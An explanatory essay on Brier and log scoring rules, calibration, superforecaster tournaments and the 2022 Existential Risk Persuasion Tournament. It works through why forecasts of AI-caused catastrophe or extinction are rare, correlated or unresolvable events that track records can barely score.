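# Scoring rules and forecasting track records for AI outcomes that rarely or never resolve

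## What do a scoring rule and a track record measure?

A probability forecast gives the chance that an event will happen, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow or a 10% chance that a government falls by June. When the question *resolves*, meaning its answer becomes known, anyone can score the forecast against what happened. A forecaster's scores on many resolved questions make up a track record, and a good track record is the usual reason for believing their next forecast. Meteorologists developed the method, and since 2011 the US intelligence community has sponsored tournaments that apply it to world politics.

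Some questions about artificial intelligence are hard to score. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an organisation that studies forecasting methods, asked two groups for the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, generalists who had earned top scores in earlier tournaments, gave a median of 0.38%. Experts on AI gave a median of 3%, about eight times as high. The two figures have very different implications for policy, but Rose Hadshar, who wrote up these results with the Institute, notes that nobody will know for many decades which forecasts were more accurate.

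### The Brier score and the log score

*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) gives the two dominant scoring formulas and notes that the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses one and its rival Metaculus uses the other. Here, q is the forecast probability, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

- The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is (q − y)². It runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for a forecast of certainty in the wrong direction.
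- The log score is −ln(the probability given to what happened). It also starts at 0, but it has no upper limit.

Lower is better under both. A forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions.

Take a forecast of 75%. If the event happens, the Brier score is (0.75 − 1)² = 0.0625 and the log score is −ln 0.75 = 0.29. If the event does not happen, the Brier score is 0.75² = 0.5625 and the log score is −ln 0.25 = 1.39. (Some studies add up the squared errors on "yes" and on "no", which doubles every Brier score. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, do this, so the same successful 75% forecast gets 0.125 in their paper, on a scale from 0 to 2.)

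The two extinction forecasts look like this beside it:

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, no event | Log, event happens | Log, no event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.0625 | 0.5625 | 0.29 | 1.39 |
| 3% | 0.9409 | 0.0009 | 3.51 | 0.030 |
| 0.38% | 0.9924 | 0.000014 | 5.57 | 0.004 |

If humanity survives the century, the superforecasters' median will score slightly better than the experts' median under both rules. If it does not, the experts' median will score better, by 0.05 under the Brier score and by about 2 under the log score. The log score gives a much larger penalty for assigning a low probability to an event that then occurs, and the penalty is infinite if the forecast was 0%.

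### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

A scoring rule is useful only if forecasters cannot improve their expected score by reporting a probability they don't believe. Rules with this property are called *proper*. The Brier score is proper, and the proof takes a few lines.

Suppose the event has probability p and the forecaster reports q. With probability p the event happens and the loss is (1 − q)². With probability 1 − p it does not, and the loss is q². The expected loss is therefore

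p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster cannot change p(1 − p), which comes from the uncertainty of the event. The other term, (q − p)², is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. So the honest report has the lowest expected loss, and any other report increases the expected loss by the square of its distance from p. The log score is also proper, because its expected loss, −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), is lowest only at q = p.

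A small change to a scoring rule can make it improper. Suppose a tournament penalized forecasters by the absolute difference between forecast and outcome instead of the squared difference. A forecaster who believes the probability is p and reports q would have an expected loss of p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + q(1 − 2p). For any p below one half, this loss increases with q, so the best report is zero. Someone who thought the risk of extinction was 3% and someone who thought it was 40% would both do best by reporting 0%.

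If p in this proof is the forecaster's own belief, the proof shows that the forecaster has no incentive to report a different number. A track record depends on reading p as the real frequency of such events. The proof then shows that the better-informed forecaster scores better *on average*, and the averaging needs many resolved questions. The expected penalty for an inaccurate forecast can also be small. If the true chance of AI extinction were 0.38%, a forecaster who said 3% would have an expected loss only 0.0262², or about 0.0007, above the minimum.

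### Calibration and discrimination

An average score mixes different abilities. *Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of all the events a calibrated forecaster puts at 10%, about one in ten happens. *Discrimination* is the ability to give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that do not. Waghmare and Ziegel give the standard decomposition of an expected proper score:

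score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

For the Brier score, the uncertainty term is b(1 − b), where b is the base rate (the share of questions in the set that came out "yes").

An invented example shows why a record needs both abilities. Three forecasters answer the same 100 questions, and 20 of the events happen.

- Ann says 20% every time.
- Ben says 80% on 20 questions, of which 16 happen, and 5% on the other 80, of which 4 happen.
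- Cal sorts the questions into the same two piles as Ben but says 50% for the first and 40% for the second.

| | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Cal | 0.116 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.186 |

Ann is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which events to prepare for. Cal knows as much as Ben about which events are more likely, yet scores worse than Ann because Cal's probabilities are far off. A decision-maker who believed Cal's 40% forecasts would spend heavily on threats that happen one time in twenty.

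Discrimination can also be plotted as a trade-off between correctly flagged events and false alarms. *False Dichotomy Alert*, by Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, plots hypothetical curves that roughly match tournament results. On these curves, superforecasters who flag half of the events that happen would also flag 16% of the events that do not, compared with 31% for ordinary forecasters. Nobody can plot such a curve for human extinction, because the curve requires both events that happened and events that did not.

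The uncertainty term, b(1 − b), is about 0.001 in a set of questions where one event in a thousand happens. A forecaster who says 0.1% to every question gets a Brier score of 0.001, which looks much better than Ben's 0.07 but takes no skill beyond knowing the base rate. Brier scores are comparable only between people who answered the same questions, and the questions have to be hard enough to distinguish skilled forecasters from unskilled ones.

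### How tournaments pick superforecasters

IARPA, the research arm of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, sponsored the US intelligence forecasting tournaments after a National Academy of Sciences report called for systematic checks on analysts' accuracy. Five university groups competed to produce the best probabilities. According to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), the official measure was the cumulative Brier score, across time and more than 200 questions that the intelligence community chose. The questions ranged from the price of Brent crude oil to clashes in the East China Sea. The winner was the Good Judgment Project, which Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock helped to run.

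About 2,800 volunteers signed up for the project, according to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), and Tetlock called the top sixty "superforecasters". The Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters* defines them as the top 2% of the first year, whom the project then placed together in elite teams. Slate Star Codex points out that any group has a top 2% and that the data show no natural break there, although the word "superforecaster" can suggest a separate kind of person.

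Selecting the top scorers this way rewards luck as well as skill. If a year's scores were all luck, the top sixty would fall back to average the following year, as the winners of a coin-tossing contest would. But *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they avoided this drop two years in a row, over hundreds of questions on a wide range of topics. Working in elite teams could explain part of this, since teamwork also made other participants more accurate. However, Mellers and colleagues, who analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants on 199 events, also found that individual skill was surprisingly consistent over time. This is good evidence that the track record measured real skill, at least for the kind of question these forecasters were answering.

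A forecasting score depends partly on the kind of questions asked. Tetlock and colleagues report that IARPA wanted questions in a "Goldilocks zone" of difficulty, and its question writers picked events that experts judged in advance to be between 10% and 90% likely. One suitable question was whether the Assad regime would collapse in 2013. Unsuitable questions included whether the S&P 500 would rise or fall the next day, which almost nobody can predict better than chance, and whether more than 100 million people would die in a nuclear war the next day, which was too easy because everyone would correctly say "no". On more than 400 questions over four years, the average Brier scores of Tetlock's project were 25% to 70% lower than those of its comparison groups, which included a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information.

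This was a sensible way to find talented forecasters quickly, but it means the superforecasters earned their name almost entirely on questions whose reasonable answers lie between 10% and 90%. Both 0.38% and 3% are outside that range. Someone can be excellent at telling a 30% event from a 60% event without having shown any ability to tell a 3% event from a 0.38% event. Tetlock and colleagues write that nobody has tested whether their selection and training can produce teams that can assess such remote risks, and that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit to shrink toward zero as events become rarer.

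### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) set out the plan for the 2022 exercise, an attempt to extend forecasting tournaments to existential risk. The paper described ordinary tournaments as poorly suited to producing useful forecasts about that risk, because questions that resolve quickly may have little bearing on the danger, while the questions that obviously matter may take decades to resolve. It proposed asking the same people both kinds of question and requiring them to explain their reasoning to one another.

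The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Hadshar's text counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while Bridget Williams's companion article on biological risks reverses the two numbers. Williams is correct, since Hadshar's own table shows 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions.

The superforecasters came through Good Judgment Inc., which grew out of the original project. Each had received the label in the original research or performed at the top of a later short-run tournament. The experts came through advertisements and approaches to university departments, research labs and organisations that work on existential risk. They were not a random sample of their professions, so findings about them partly reflect who volunteered. Readers' comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential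 Risks”* quote the full report as saying that about 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the procedure. Participants faced 59 questions and first answered alone. They then joined online groups of their own type, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts, and revised their answers. Next, the organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and everyone argued and revised again. Most people spent dozens of hours on it. The final medians for AI were:

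| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe: more than 10% of humans die within five years | Superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts (30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction: fewer than 5,000 humans left | Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The expert rows are based on about 30 people, the AI specialists among the 80. The median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction from any cause by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. In percentage points, experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI.

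*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with payments for good arguments, did not materially change either side's views. Forecasts from other people with track records do not settle the matter either. Metaculus, which also records its users' accuracy, had an average forecast of 5% for extinction or near-extinction by 2100 in March 2026, with AI accounting for about 3 points, according to an updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). The AI portion is close to the experts' 3% and well above the superforecasters' 0.38%, though the comparison is loose because the dates and definitions differ.

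### Why a question may never get a useful score

"Nobody has scored it yet" covers several different problems, and a remedy for one of them may do nothing for another.

The simplest problem is that the resolution date is far off. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* counts 172 questions in the XPT (presumably treating each date as a separate question) and reports outcomes for 38 of them, on which superforecasters and experts had similar accuracy. The next batch resolves in 2030, and the Institute hopes eventually to compare people's accuracy on the 2024, 2030 and 2050 questions. Waiting would eventually provide the scores, but governments and companies have to decide what to do about AI well before then.

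Waiting for a question to resolve does not help much in comparing forecasters when the event is rare. The question about extinction from AI by 2030 will resolve on schedule. The experts' median probability was one in 5,000 and the superforecasters' was one in a million, a 200-fold difference and the largest ratio in the table. Yet if the answer is "no", as both groups expect, the experts' median will get a Brier score of 0.00000004 and the superforecasters' a score even closer to zero, so the result will hardly change either group's track record. Tetlock and colleagues remark that it may take centuries to learn who is well calibrated about such events, and that even then the evidence would come from a single run of history.

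Other questions depend on a condition that may never hold. After the tournament, the Institute asked participants how likely extinction by 2100 would be if artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour across the board, arrived by 2070. With that condition, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. (The starting figures differ from those in the table because only some participants answered this survey.) If no such system exists by 2070, nobody can score these forecasts. Some policy forecasts can never be scored. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock wanted to ask what would happen if a government adopted a given safety measure immediately, and they accept that nobody can check the answers, because the measure will not come into force overnight.

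Some questions use wording that no judge can apply. In the XPT, forecasters predicted how many deadly outbreaks would start with an escape from a laboratory. Since the origin of an outbreak can stay in dispute for years, as with Covid, the organisers arranged for a panel of experts to estimate the probability of a lab escape in each case; a 30% estimate would count as 0.3 of an event. Another question was whether artificial general intelligence would exist by 2030, and it resolves on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that it does. Superforecasters gave this a 1% probability and experts 9%. Both methods make a score possible, but the forecaster then has to predict the opinion of a panel or of one philosopher. The word "cause" creates a similar problem in the extinction question. If an AI system released an engineered virus, or set off a nuclear war between states, a judge would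 have to decide how much of the result to attribute to AI.

Extinction questions have a further problem of their own, because nobody would survive to score them if the event happened. The proof that the Brier score is proper used both possible outcomes: a loss of (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it does not. With extinction, only the second loss can ever enter a track record, and q² is smallest at q = 0 whatever the forecaster believes. A forecaster who cares only about the recorded score should therefore report zero, even if they privately put the risk at 3% or 30%. The log score has the same defect, because nobody would be left to apply its unlimited penalty for wrongly forecasting zero. The XPT's catastrophe question avoids this problem because up to nine in ten people could survive the event it describes, but it still has the difficulties of a distant date and a rare event.

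## How many rare events must be forecast before a record means anything?

If AI has not caused human extinction by 2100, that outcome should only slightly favour the superforecasters' median of 0.38% over the experts' 3%. The superforecasters' median implies a 99.62% probability of no such extinction, and the experts' implies 97%, so the *likelihood ratio* is 99.62/97, or about 1.03. Under Bayes' rule, a person weighing the two estimates should multiply the odds in favour of the superforecasters' figure by this ratio. Someone who thought in 2022 that the two estimates were equally likely to be right would, 78 years later, have 50.7% confidence in the superforecasters' figure.

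The catastrophe question does a little better. If no AI catastrophe happens by 2100, the ratio is 0.9787/0.88, or about 1.11, which moves the same person from 50% to 52.7%. The medians that Hadshar reports for earlier dates give smaller factors still:

| Question | Factor favouring superforecasters if it does not happen | Factor favouring experts if it does |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 1.0002 | 200 |
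| Extinction by 2050 | 1.01 | 37 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 1.03 | 7.9 |
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 1.003 | 35 |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 1.04 | 6.8 |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 1.11 | 5.6 |

A catastrophe would separate the two groups sharply, but both think it unlikely. (The factors for different dates should not be multiplied together, because a century without a catastrophe already includes the years to 2030 and 2050.)

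### Hundreds of questions for one comparison

A single question about a rare event gives very little evidence about who forecasts better, but a long series might give more. Across many independent questions, each about an event with a true chance of 0.1%, one forecaster might always say 0.1% and a rival always 1%. The odds in favour of the better forecaster then grow by a factor of 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, each time an event doesn't happen, and shrink by a factor of ten each time one does.

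To find out how fast the evidence builds up on average, take logarithms, so that the factors add instead of multiplying. If the true rate is p and the rival says q, the expected gain per question is

D = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This is also the expected gap between the two forecasters' log scores. For p = 0.1% and q = 1%, D is 0.00674. A likelihood ratio of 20 would turn even odds into about 95% confidence, and ln 20 is about 3.0. So the evidence reaches that level, on average, after 3.0/0.00674 questions, or about 445. The same formula gives the number for other pairs:

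| True rate | Rival's forecast | Independent questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 16 |
| 60% | 30% | 16 |
| 3% | 0.38% | 83 |
| 0.38% | 3% | 160 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 213 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 445 |
| 0.02% | 0.0001% | about 3,500 |
| 0.0001% | 0.02% | about 15,500 |

The last two rows use the experts' and superforecasters' medians for extinction by 2030. It takes fewer questions to detect a forecaster who says 0.1% when the true rate is 1% than one who says 1% when the true rate is 0.1%. This is because at a true rate of 1% some events will happen, and each one shifts the odds tenfold toward the 1% forecast. Overestimates of a rare risk can only be detected slowly, as non-events accumulate.

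These numbers are averages, and individual records vary a lot around them. In the 445-question case, there is a 64% chance that no event happens, and the record then favours the better forecaster by 56 to 1. There is a 29% chance of exactly one event, which cuts that ratio to under 6 to 1. In the remaining 7% of cases, two or more events happen and the record favours the worse forecaster. The 213-question case is worse in one respect, because with a true rate of 1% there is a 12% chance of seeing no event, and the record then favours the forecaster who said 0.1% by about seven to one.

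The superforecasters earned their reputation on about 400 questions, most with probabilities between 10% and 90%. In that range, 16 questions can be enough to tell two quite different forecasters apart. A tournament of about 400 questions, all on one-in-a-thousand events, would fall slightly short of the 445 needed.

Statisticians use the *rule of three* to rule out a given event rate when there is no rival forecast to compare. If n independent trials produce no event, the highest rate consistent with the data at 95% confidence is about 3/n. The rule comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. Excluding a 1% rate takes about 300 trials without an event, and excluding a 0.1% rate takes about 3,000. Excluding the experts' 3% chance of extinction would take about 100 centuries like this one without an extinction.

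### Why correlated questions count for fewer

All these figures assume independent questions. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) analyzes what happens without that assumption. If m questions fall into blocks of b, and the questions within a block always have the same answer, there are effectively only m/b independent questions. A set of 445 questions in blocks of ten therefore counts as about 45, and reaching the original standard would take 4,450.

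Real correlation is messier than this. Their example is a US election, in which neighbouring districts swing together for local reasons and every district also moves a little with the national mood. They therefore allow each event to depend strongly on up to b others and weakly on all the rest. With this looser definition, the number of events that guarantees a good choice of forecaster grows with the square of b.

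They also describe a case in which more questions do not help. Suppose a coin toss decides whether every event in a set has a 25% chance or a 75% chance, and nobody can know the result in advance. The right forecast for each event is 50%. Yet after enough questions, a perfect forecaster who says 50% will look worse than one of two rivals, one who always says 25% and another who always says 75%. Even with thousands of questions, the ranking depends only on the coin toss.

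The outcomes of questions about AI risk are probably correlated. Whether AI causes a catastrophe by 2050, causes extinction by 2100 or disables a national power grid in the 2040s depends in each case on how capable AI systems become and how soon. If progress stalls, all three questions will probably resolve "no", and a forecaster who expected a stall will look right three times for one reason. The XPT's three dates for extinction are an extreme case, since a "no" for 2100 also means a "no" for 2030 and 2050.

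### The forecaster who always says zero

Choosing forecasters by their scores on a small sample of rare events can also favor the worse forecaster. Suppose a contest has 20 independent questions, each about an event with a 1% chance. One forecaster knows this and says 1% every time. Another says 0% every time, perhaps because they have never seen such an event. If none of the events happens, the second forecaster gets a perfect Brier score of 0 and the first gets 0.0001. The chance that none happens is 0.99²⁰, so the forecaster who ignores the risk wins about 82% of the time. With 100 questions, that forecaster still wins about 37% of the time.

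In contests of this size, a single event puts the calibrated forecaster ahead. Past 200 questions, one event is no longer enough because the calibrated forecaster's tiny penalties have added up. The always-zero forecaster still wins about 20% of contests with 300 questions and 12% of those with 500. These results are consistent with the proof that the Brier score is proper, which concerns expected scores. The calibrated forecaster's expected score is better by 0.0001 per question, but the winner of a contest is determined by the scores from a single run.

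Suppose 1,000 people enter the 20-question contest, and 50 of them always forecast 0% while everyone else correctly forecasts 1%. In 82% of runs, those 50 share first place. An organiser who then picked the top 2% would get a panel entirely of people who think the risk does not exist, and might ask that panel about human extinction. The log score would not prevent this, because its infinite penalty for a forecast of 0% applies only if an event happens.

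A longer record does not always fix this, because a forecaster who always says 0% may be competing with one whose forecasts are even further from the truth. Madeka (2017), in *Accurate Prediction of Electoral Outcomes*, considers an event with a 10% chance each day. One forecaster always says 0% and another always says 25%. Over 100 days, the first has an expected Brier loss of 1 above the minimum and the second has 2.25, since the penalty depends on the squared distance from the true probability. Likewise, if the true rate is 1%, a forecaster who always says 0% has a better expected Brier score than anyone who says more than 2%, and adding questions makes that forecaster more likely to score better.

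Most tournaments mix rare events with ordinary ones, and the rare events hardly affect the ranking. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical set of 100 questions, half about coin tosses and half about events with a 5% chance. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin tosses, and gets an average Brier score of about 0.125. Another knows only the base rate of the rare events but has enough insight into the coin tosses to cut the score on them from 0.25 to 0.15. The second forecaster wins with a lower average score of about 0.10. The first would be far more valuable to someone who wants warning of disasters.

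Forecasters can also improve their average score by choosing which questions to answer. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) prove that a person whose Brier score is p(1 − p) should skip any question with a probability between p and 1 − p, even when they know that probability exactly. Someone with a score of 0.16, for example, should answer only questions below 20% or above 80%. Near-certain questions, such as whether a very unlikely disaster will happen this year, are therefore an effective way to pad a track record.

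### Prizes reward gambling

The forecasters so far have all reported what they believed, but a prize for the best score gives them a reason not to. Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, describe a contest with one question, whose true chance is 50%, and three entrants who forecast 50%, 90% and 10%. The first entrant is exactly right but cannot win, because the 90% forecast scores best if the event happens and the 10% forecast scores best if it doesn't. That entrant could win only by forecasting above 90% or below 10%.

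Some forecasters deliberately tailor their entries to win contests. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict US college basketball games, modelled what the other contestants were likely to submit, then searched for the entry with the best chance of winning a prize. The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, whom Paleka and colleagues quote, also tried to maximise the chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each answer.

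Sempere and Lawsen ran simulations to measure how much forecasters can gain by distorting their forecasts. In a tournament of five questions with numerical answers, they entered a perfect predictor, who knew the exact distribution each answer would be drawn from, against 30 ordinary players. The perfect predictor finished in the top three in 13.46% of runs when honest, 16.2% when distorting one answer and 17.3% when distorting two. They also simulated a tournament of ten yes-or-no questions 10,000 times, with four groups of forecasters. Skilled forecasters who changed their forecast closest to 50% to either 0% or 100% at random did best, followed by unskilled forecasters who got lucky. Honest skilled forecasters reached the top five least often.

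The cause is a trade-off between mean and variance. Distorting a forecast worsens the expected score but makes the score more variable, and only the highest scores win prizes. In the five-question design, the gain from distorting a single answer largely disappeared once the tournament had about ten questions, which is encouraging for records built on hundreds of independent questions.

When questions are correlated, forecasters have an incentive to gamble again, however long the series. In an example by Paleka and colleagues, a hidden fair coin decides whether every later coin in a series lands heads two-thirds of the time or one-third. An honest forecaster says 50% each time and gets a log score of 0.69 per toss, where lower is better. A gambler who always says two-thirds gets 0.64 if the coins favor heads and 0.87 if they favor tails, which averages to a worse score of about 0.75. But a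 large field will include gamblers on both sides, and over a long series one of them will almost certainly beat the honest forecaster. Paleka and colleagues also give a real example, a set of questions about US policy in 2025 posed before the 2024 presidential election. The best way to come top was to pick a winner and answer every question as though that candidate had already won. They propose testing forecasters over several separate periods, with different hidden events behind each.

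These incentives can push forecasts of rare events in either direction. In the 20-question contest, a person whose rivals all say 1% should say zero, and will win 82% of the time. But if a hundred rivals already say zero, a person who joins them has to share the prize with all of them, and can expect less than 1% of it on average. That person would do better to say 1% and collect the whole prize in the 18% of runs in which at least one of the events happens. A contest winner's forecast, whether low or high, may therefore reflect the other entrants' forecasts more than the risk.

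Superforecasters earn their title by ranking high, and Sempere and Lawsen found a flaw in the formula that the public site Good Judgment Open used to award scores. The site weighted each forecast by the share of the question's open period that it covered. An early resolution shortened that period, so early forecasts counted for more. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, and otherwise the question stays open for a year and resolves "no". A forecaster who believes 10% gets the best expected score by saying 74% for the first two weeks. Good Judgment Inc. told Sempere and Lawsen that it had reported the problem to IARPA during the original tournament, but that the other participants voted to leave it alone. They estimated that exploiting the flaw could give an advantage of 10% to 20%. According to Good Judgment, the superforecasters beat the other research teams by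 35% to 72%, so they would have won anyway.

People also stop caring about their scores on long questions, and no formula can fix that. One top-ranked forecaster on another platform commented on a question that could resolve "yes" early or "no" about five years later. They wrote that a "yes" would earn them a lot of points, but that by the time of a "no" the score would probably not matter to them. Forecasters have even less reason to be careful on a question that resolves in 2100.

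### A contest in which honesty pays

Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, prove that no contest with a fixed rule for choosing the winner can always give forecasters a strict incentive to be honest. Their solution is a lottery. With n forecasters and one event, forecaster i wins the prize with probability

1/n + (1/n) × (i's score − the average score of the others),

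where the score is 1 minus the Brier score, so that higher is better. Everyone starts with an equal chance, and accuracy moves it up or down. The chances always add up to 1. Since nobody can influence the scores of the others, the best way to raise one's own chance is to raise one's own expected score, which under a proper scoring rule means telling the truth.

Suppose one forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance of happening and another says 90%. If the higher score wins the prize and the first forecaster honestly reports 80%, they win only if the event doesn't happen, which by their own estimate has a 20% chance. Saying 95% would raise their chance of winning to 80%. Under the lottery, they have a 50.5% chance of winning if they report 80% and a 49.4% chance if they say 95%.

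The design that encourages honest forecasts also makes the lottery barely sensitive to skill. With n forecasters, no one's chance of winning can exceed 2/n. If the lottery were used to choose between the superforecasters' and the experts' median extinction forecasts after a century without extinction, it would pick the superforecasters' with a probability of 50.04%.

Witkowski and colleagues run a separate lottery for each event and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the events are independent, the chance of picking the most accurate forecaster approaches 100% as the number of events grows. Frongillo and colleagues showed in 2021 that this method requires on the order of n log n events, where n is the number of forecasters. They propose a single lottery in which a forecaster's chance of winning grows exponentially with their total score. This makes honesty approximately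 optimal and requires on the order of log(n)/ε² events, where ε is the largest shortfall in accuracy that the organiser will tolerate. In general, no method can improve on that order, even if every forecaster is honest.

For rare events, ε has to be tiny. Accuracy here means squared distance from the true probability. If the true probability is 0.1%, a forecaster who says 1% falls short by only 0.000081, which makes 1/ε² about 150 million. The guarantee covers every sort of question, including noisy ones near 50%, so it overstates the number needed when everyone knows the events are rare. The 445 questions from the likelihood-ratio calculation are a better guide, but an organiser who wants both honest reports and the ability to tell 0.1% from 1% should expect to need more than that.

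### Tests that an ignorant forecaster can pass

A government might prefer to examine one forecaster alone and declare a pass or a fail. If it tests for calibration, which seems a natural choice, a forecaster who knows nothing about the subject could eventually pass. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, survey theorems about such tests, beginning with their own from 1998. Their theorem shows that a person who knows nothing about the weather can follow a procedure that, in the long run, will almost surely be calibrated on every possible sequence of rainy and dry days.

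Calibration is easy if it rains every second day, because a forecaster who says 50% every day is perfectly calibrated. For an arbitrary sequence, the argument treats forecasting as a game against an opponent, called Nature, who chooses the weather to make the forecaster look as badly calibrated as possible.

1. Suppose Nature had to announce its strategy first, including any dice it planned to roll. The forecaster could then work out the chance of rain each day, round it to the nearest hundredth, say, and be calibrated up to the rounding.
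2. In a game of this kind, by the minimax theorem, a player who moves first and may randomise can do as well as one who moves second.
3. So some randomised forecasting method works against everything Nature might do, with no knowledge of Nature's strategy.

The forecaster has to randomise. Against a predictable forecaster, Nature could make it rain exactly when the forecast was below 50%.

In 2003, Alvaro Sandroni extended the result from calibration to a very broad class of tests. His theorem covers any test that reaches a verdict after a finite number of forecasts and passes a true expert with high probability (say 95%), whatever process generates the outcomes. For every such test, there is a method that lets a forecaster who knows how the test works, but nothing about the subject, pass with at least the same probability on any sequence of outcomes. Keeping the test secret does not help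 much, because the forecaster can treat it as a random mixture of known tests, and a mixture of tests that pass true experts also passes true experts.

*Manipulability of Future‐Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) shows that a test an ignorant forecaster cannot pass must use predictions that are contingent on data not yet observed. An examiner would have to ask what the forecaster would say in 2035 if a certain event had happened by 2030, and count the answer even if the event never happened. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructs such a test. The test's practical value is doubtful because it requires the forecaster's complete forecasting method, covering every possible history, while a track record contains only the forecasts made along the history that took place.

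Another way to avoid this problem is to assume something about the world in advance, for instance that its patterns are simple enough to learn from data, and fail anyone whose forecasts do not fit that assumption. A test can also rely on the limits of computation. Lance Fortnow and Vohra designed a fast test in 2009 that an ignorant forecaster can pass only by factoring large numbers, for which there is probably no efficient method. Someone bluffing on ordinary political questions is unlikely to use the elaborate strategies that the theorems describe, so the theorems give little reason to doubt the superforecasters' record on such questions.

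With rare events, however, a bluffer needs only a simple strategy. If 100 independent events each have a 0.1% chance, there is a 90% chance that none of them happens. An expert who knows these odds will therefore most likely have a record of 100 forecasts of 0.1% and 100 non-events. A test that reliably passes true experts must pass that record, and anyone can produce it by writing down 0.1% a hundred times.

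### Comparing forecasters with one another

Proper scoring rules used to judge a single forecaster are also subject to these theorems. Foster and Vohra point out that a score shows whether a forecaster knows the true probabilities only if the examiner knows the best achievable score, which depends on those same unknown probabilities. Scoring rules are useful for comparing two forecasters, because the unknown best score is the same for both and cancels out.

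Testing forecasters against each other can expose a bluffer. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, study two forecasters, one of whom knows the true probabilities. A test based on the likelihood ratio between them can identify the informed one within a fixed time, to any desired reliability, unless the other's forecasts are also close to the truth. Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, propose checking each forecaster's calibration separately for each combination of forecasts. An examiner would collect all the questions on which one person said 30% and another said 60%, and check how often the event happened. The true expert passes whatever the others do. A bluffer can no longer rely on a method that works for every sequence of events, because whether the bluffer passes now also depends on the expert's forecasts.

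One difficulty in comparing the XPT's superforecasters with its experts is the number of questions required. Their estimates of 0.38% and 3% are less than three percentage points apart, and it would take between 83 and 160 independent questions with the same pair of forecasts to tell which was right.

The other is that the method assumes somebody in the comparison knows the truth. In another 2009 paper, which Foster and Vohra summarise, Olszewski and Sandroni found that forecasters who are all ignorant can, without coordinating, produce false forecasts that pass the comparison however events turn out. The superforecasters and the experts may well both be ignorant of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. If so, the better score would show only which group was less mistaken or luckier.

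## Would a different scoring rule solve the problem?

The Brier score hardly distinguishes a small risk from no risk, so one might hope that another rule would get more out of the same outcomes. The log score is the obvious candidate. Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.1%. The table shows how much each forecast adds to the expected loss, compared with honestly reporting 0.1%. (The log losses are in nats, the unit that natural logarithms give.)

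| Forecast | Extra Brier loss | Extra log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.000001 | infinite |
| 0.00001% (one in ten million) | 0.000001 | 0.0082 |
| 0.01% | 0.0000008 | 0.0014 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.000081 | 0.0067 |
| 10% | 0.0098 | 0.10 |

Under the Brier score, a forecaster who puts the risk at zero loses one millionth, and one who overstates it tenfold, at 1%, loses 81 times as much. The log score reverses that order. Even a forecast of one in ten million scores worse than a forecast of 1%.

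The Brier score depends on the gap in percentage points between forecast and outcome, and 0.1% is only a tenth of a point from zero. If p is the true chance and q the forecast, the expected Brier loss changes with q at a rate of 2(q − p), and the expected log loss at a rate of (q − p)/[q(1 − q)]. The divisor q(1 − q) is 0.25 at 50% but only about 0.001 at 0.1%. Relative to the Brier score, the log score therefore gives about 250 times as much weight to a small error near 0.1% as to an equal error near 50%.

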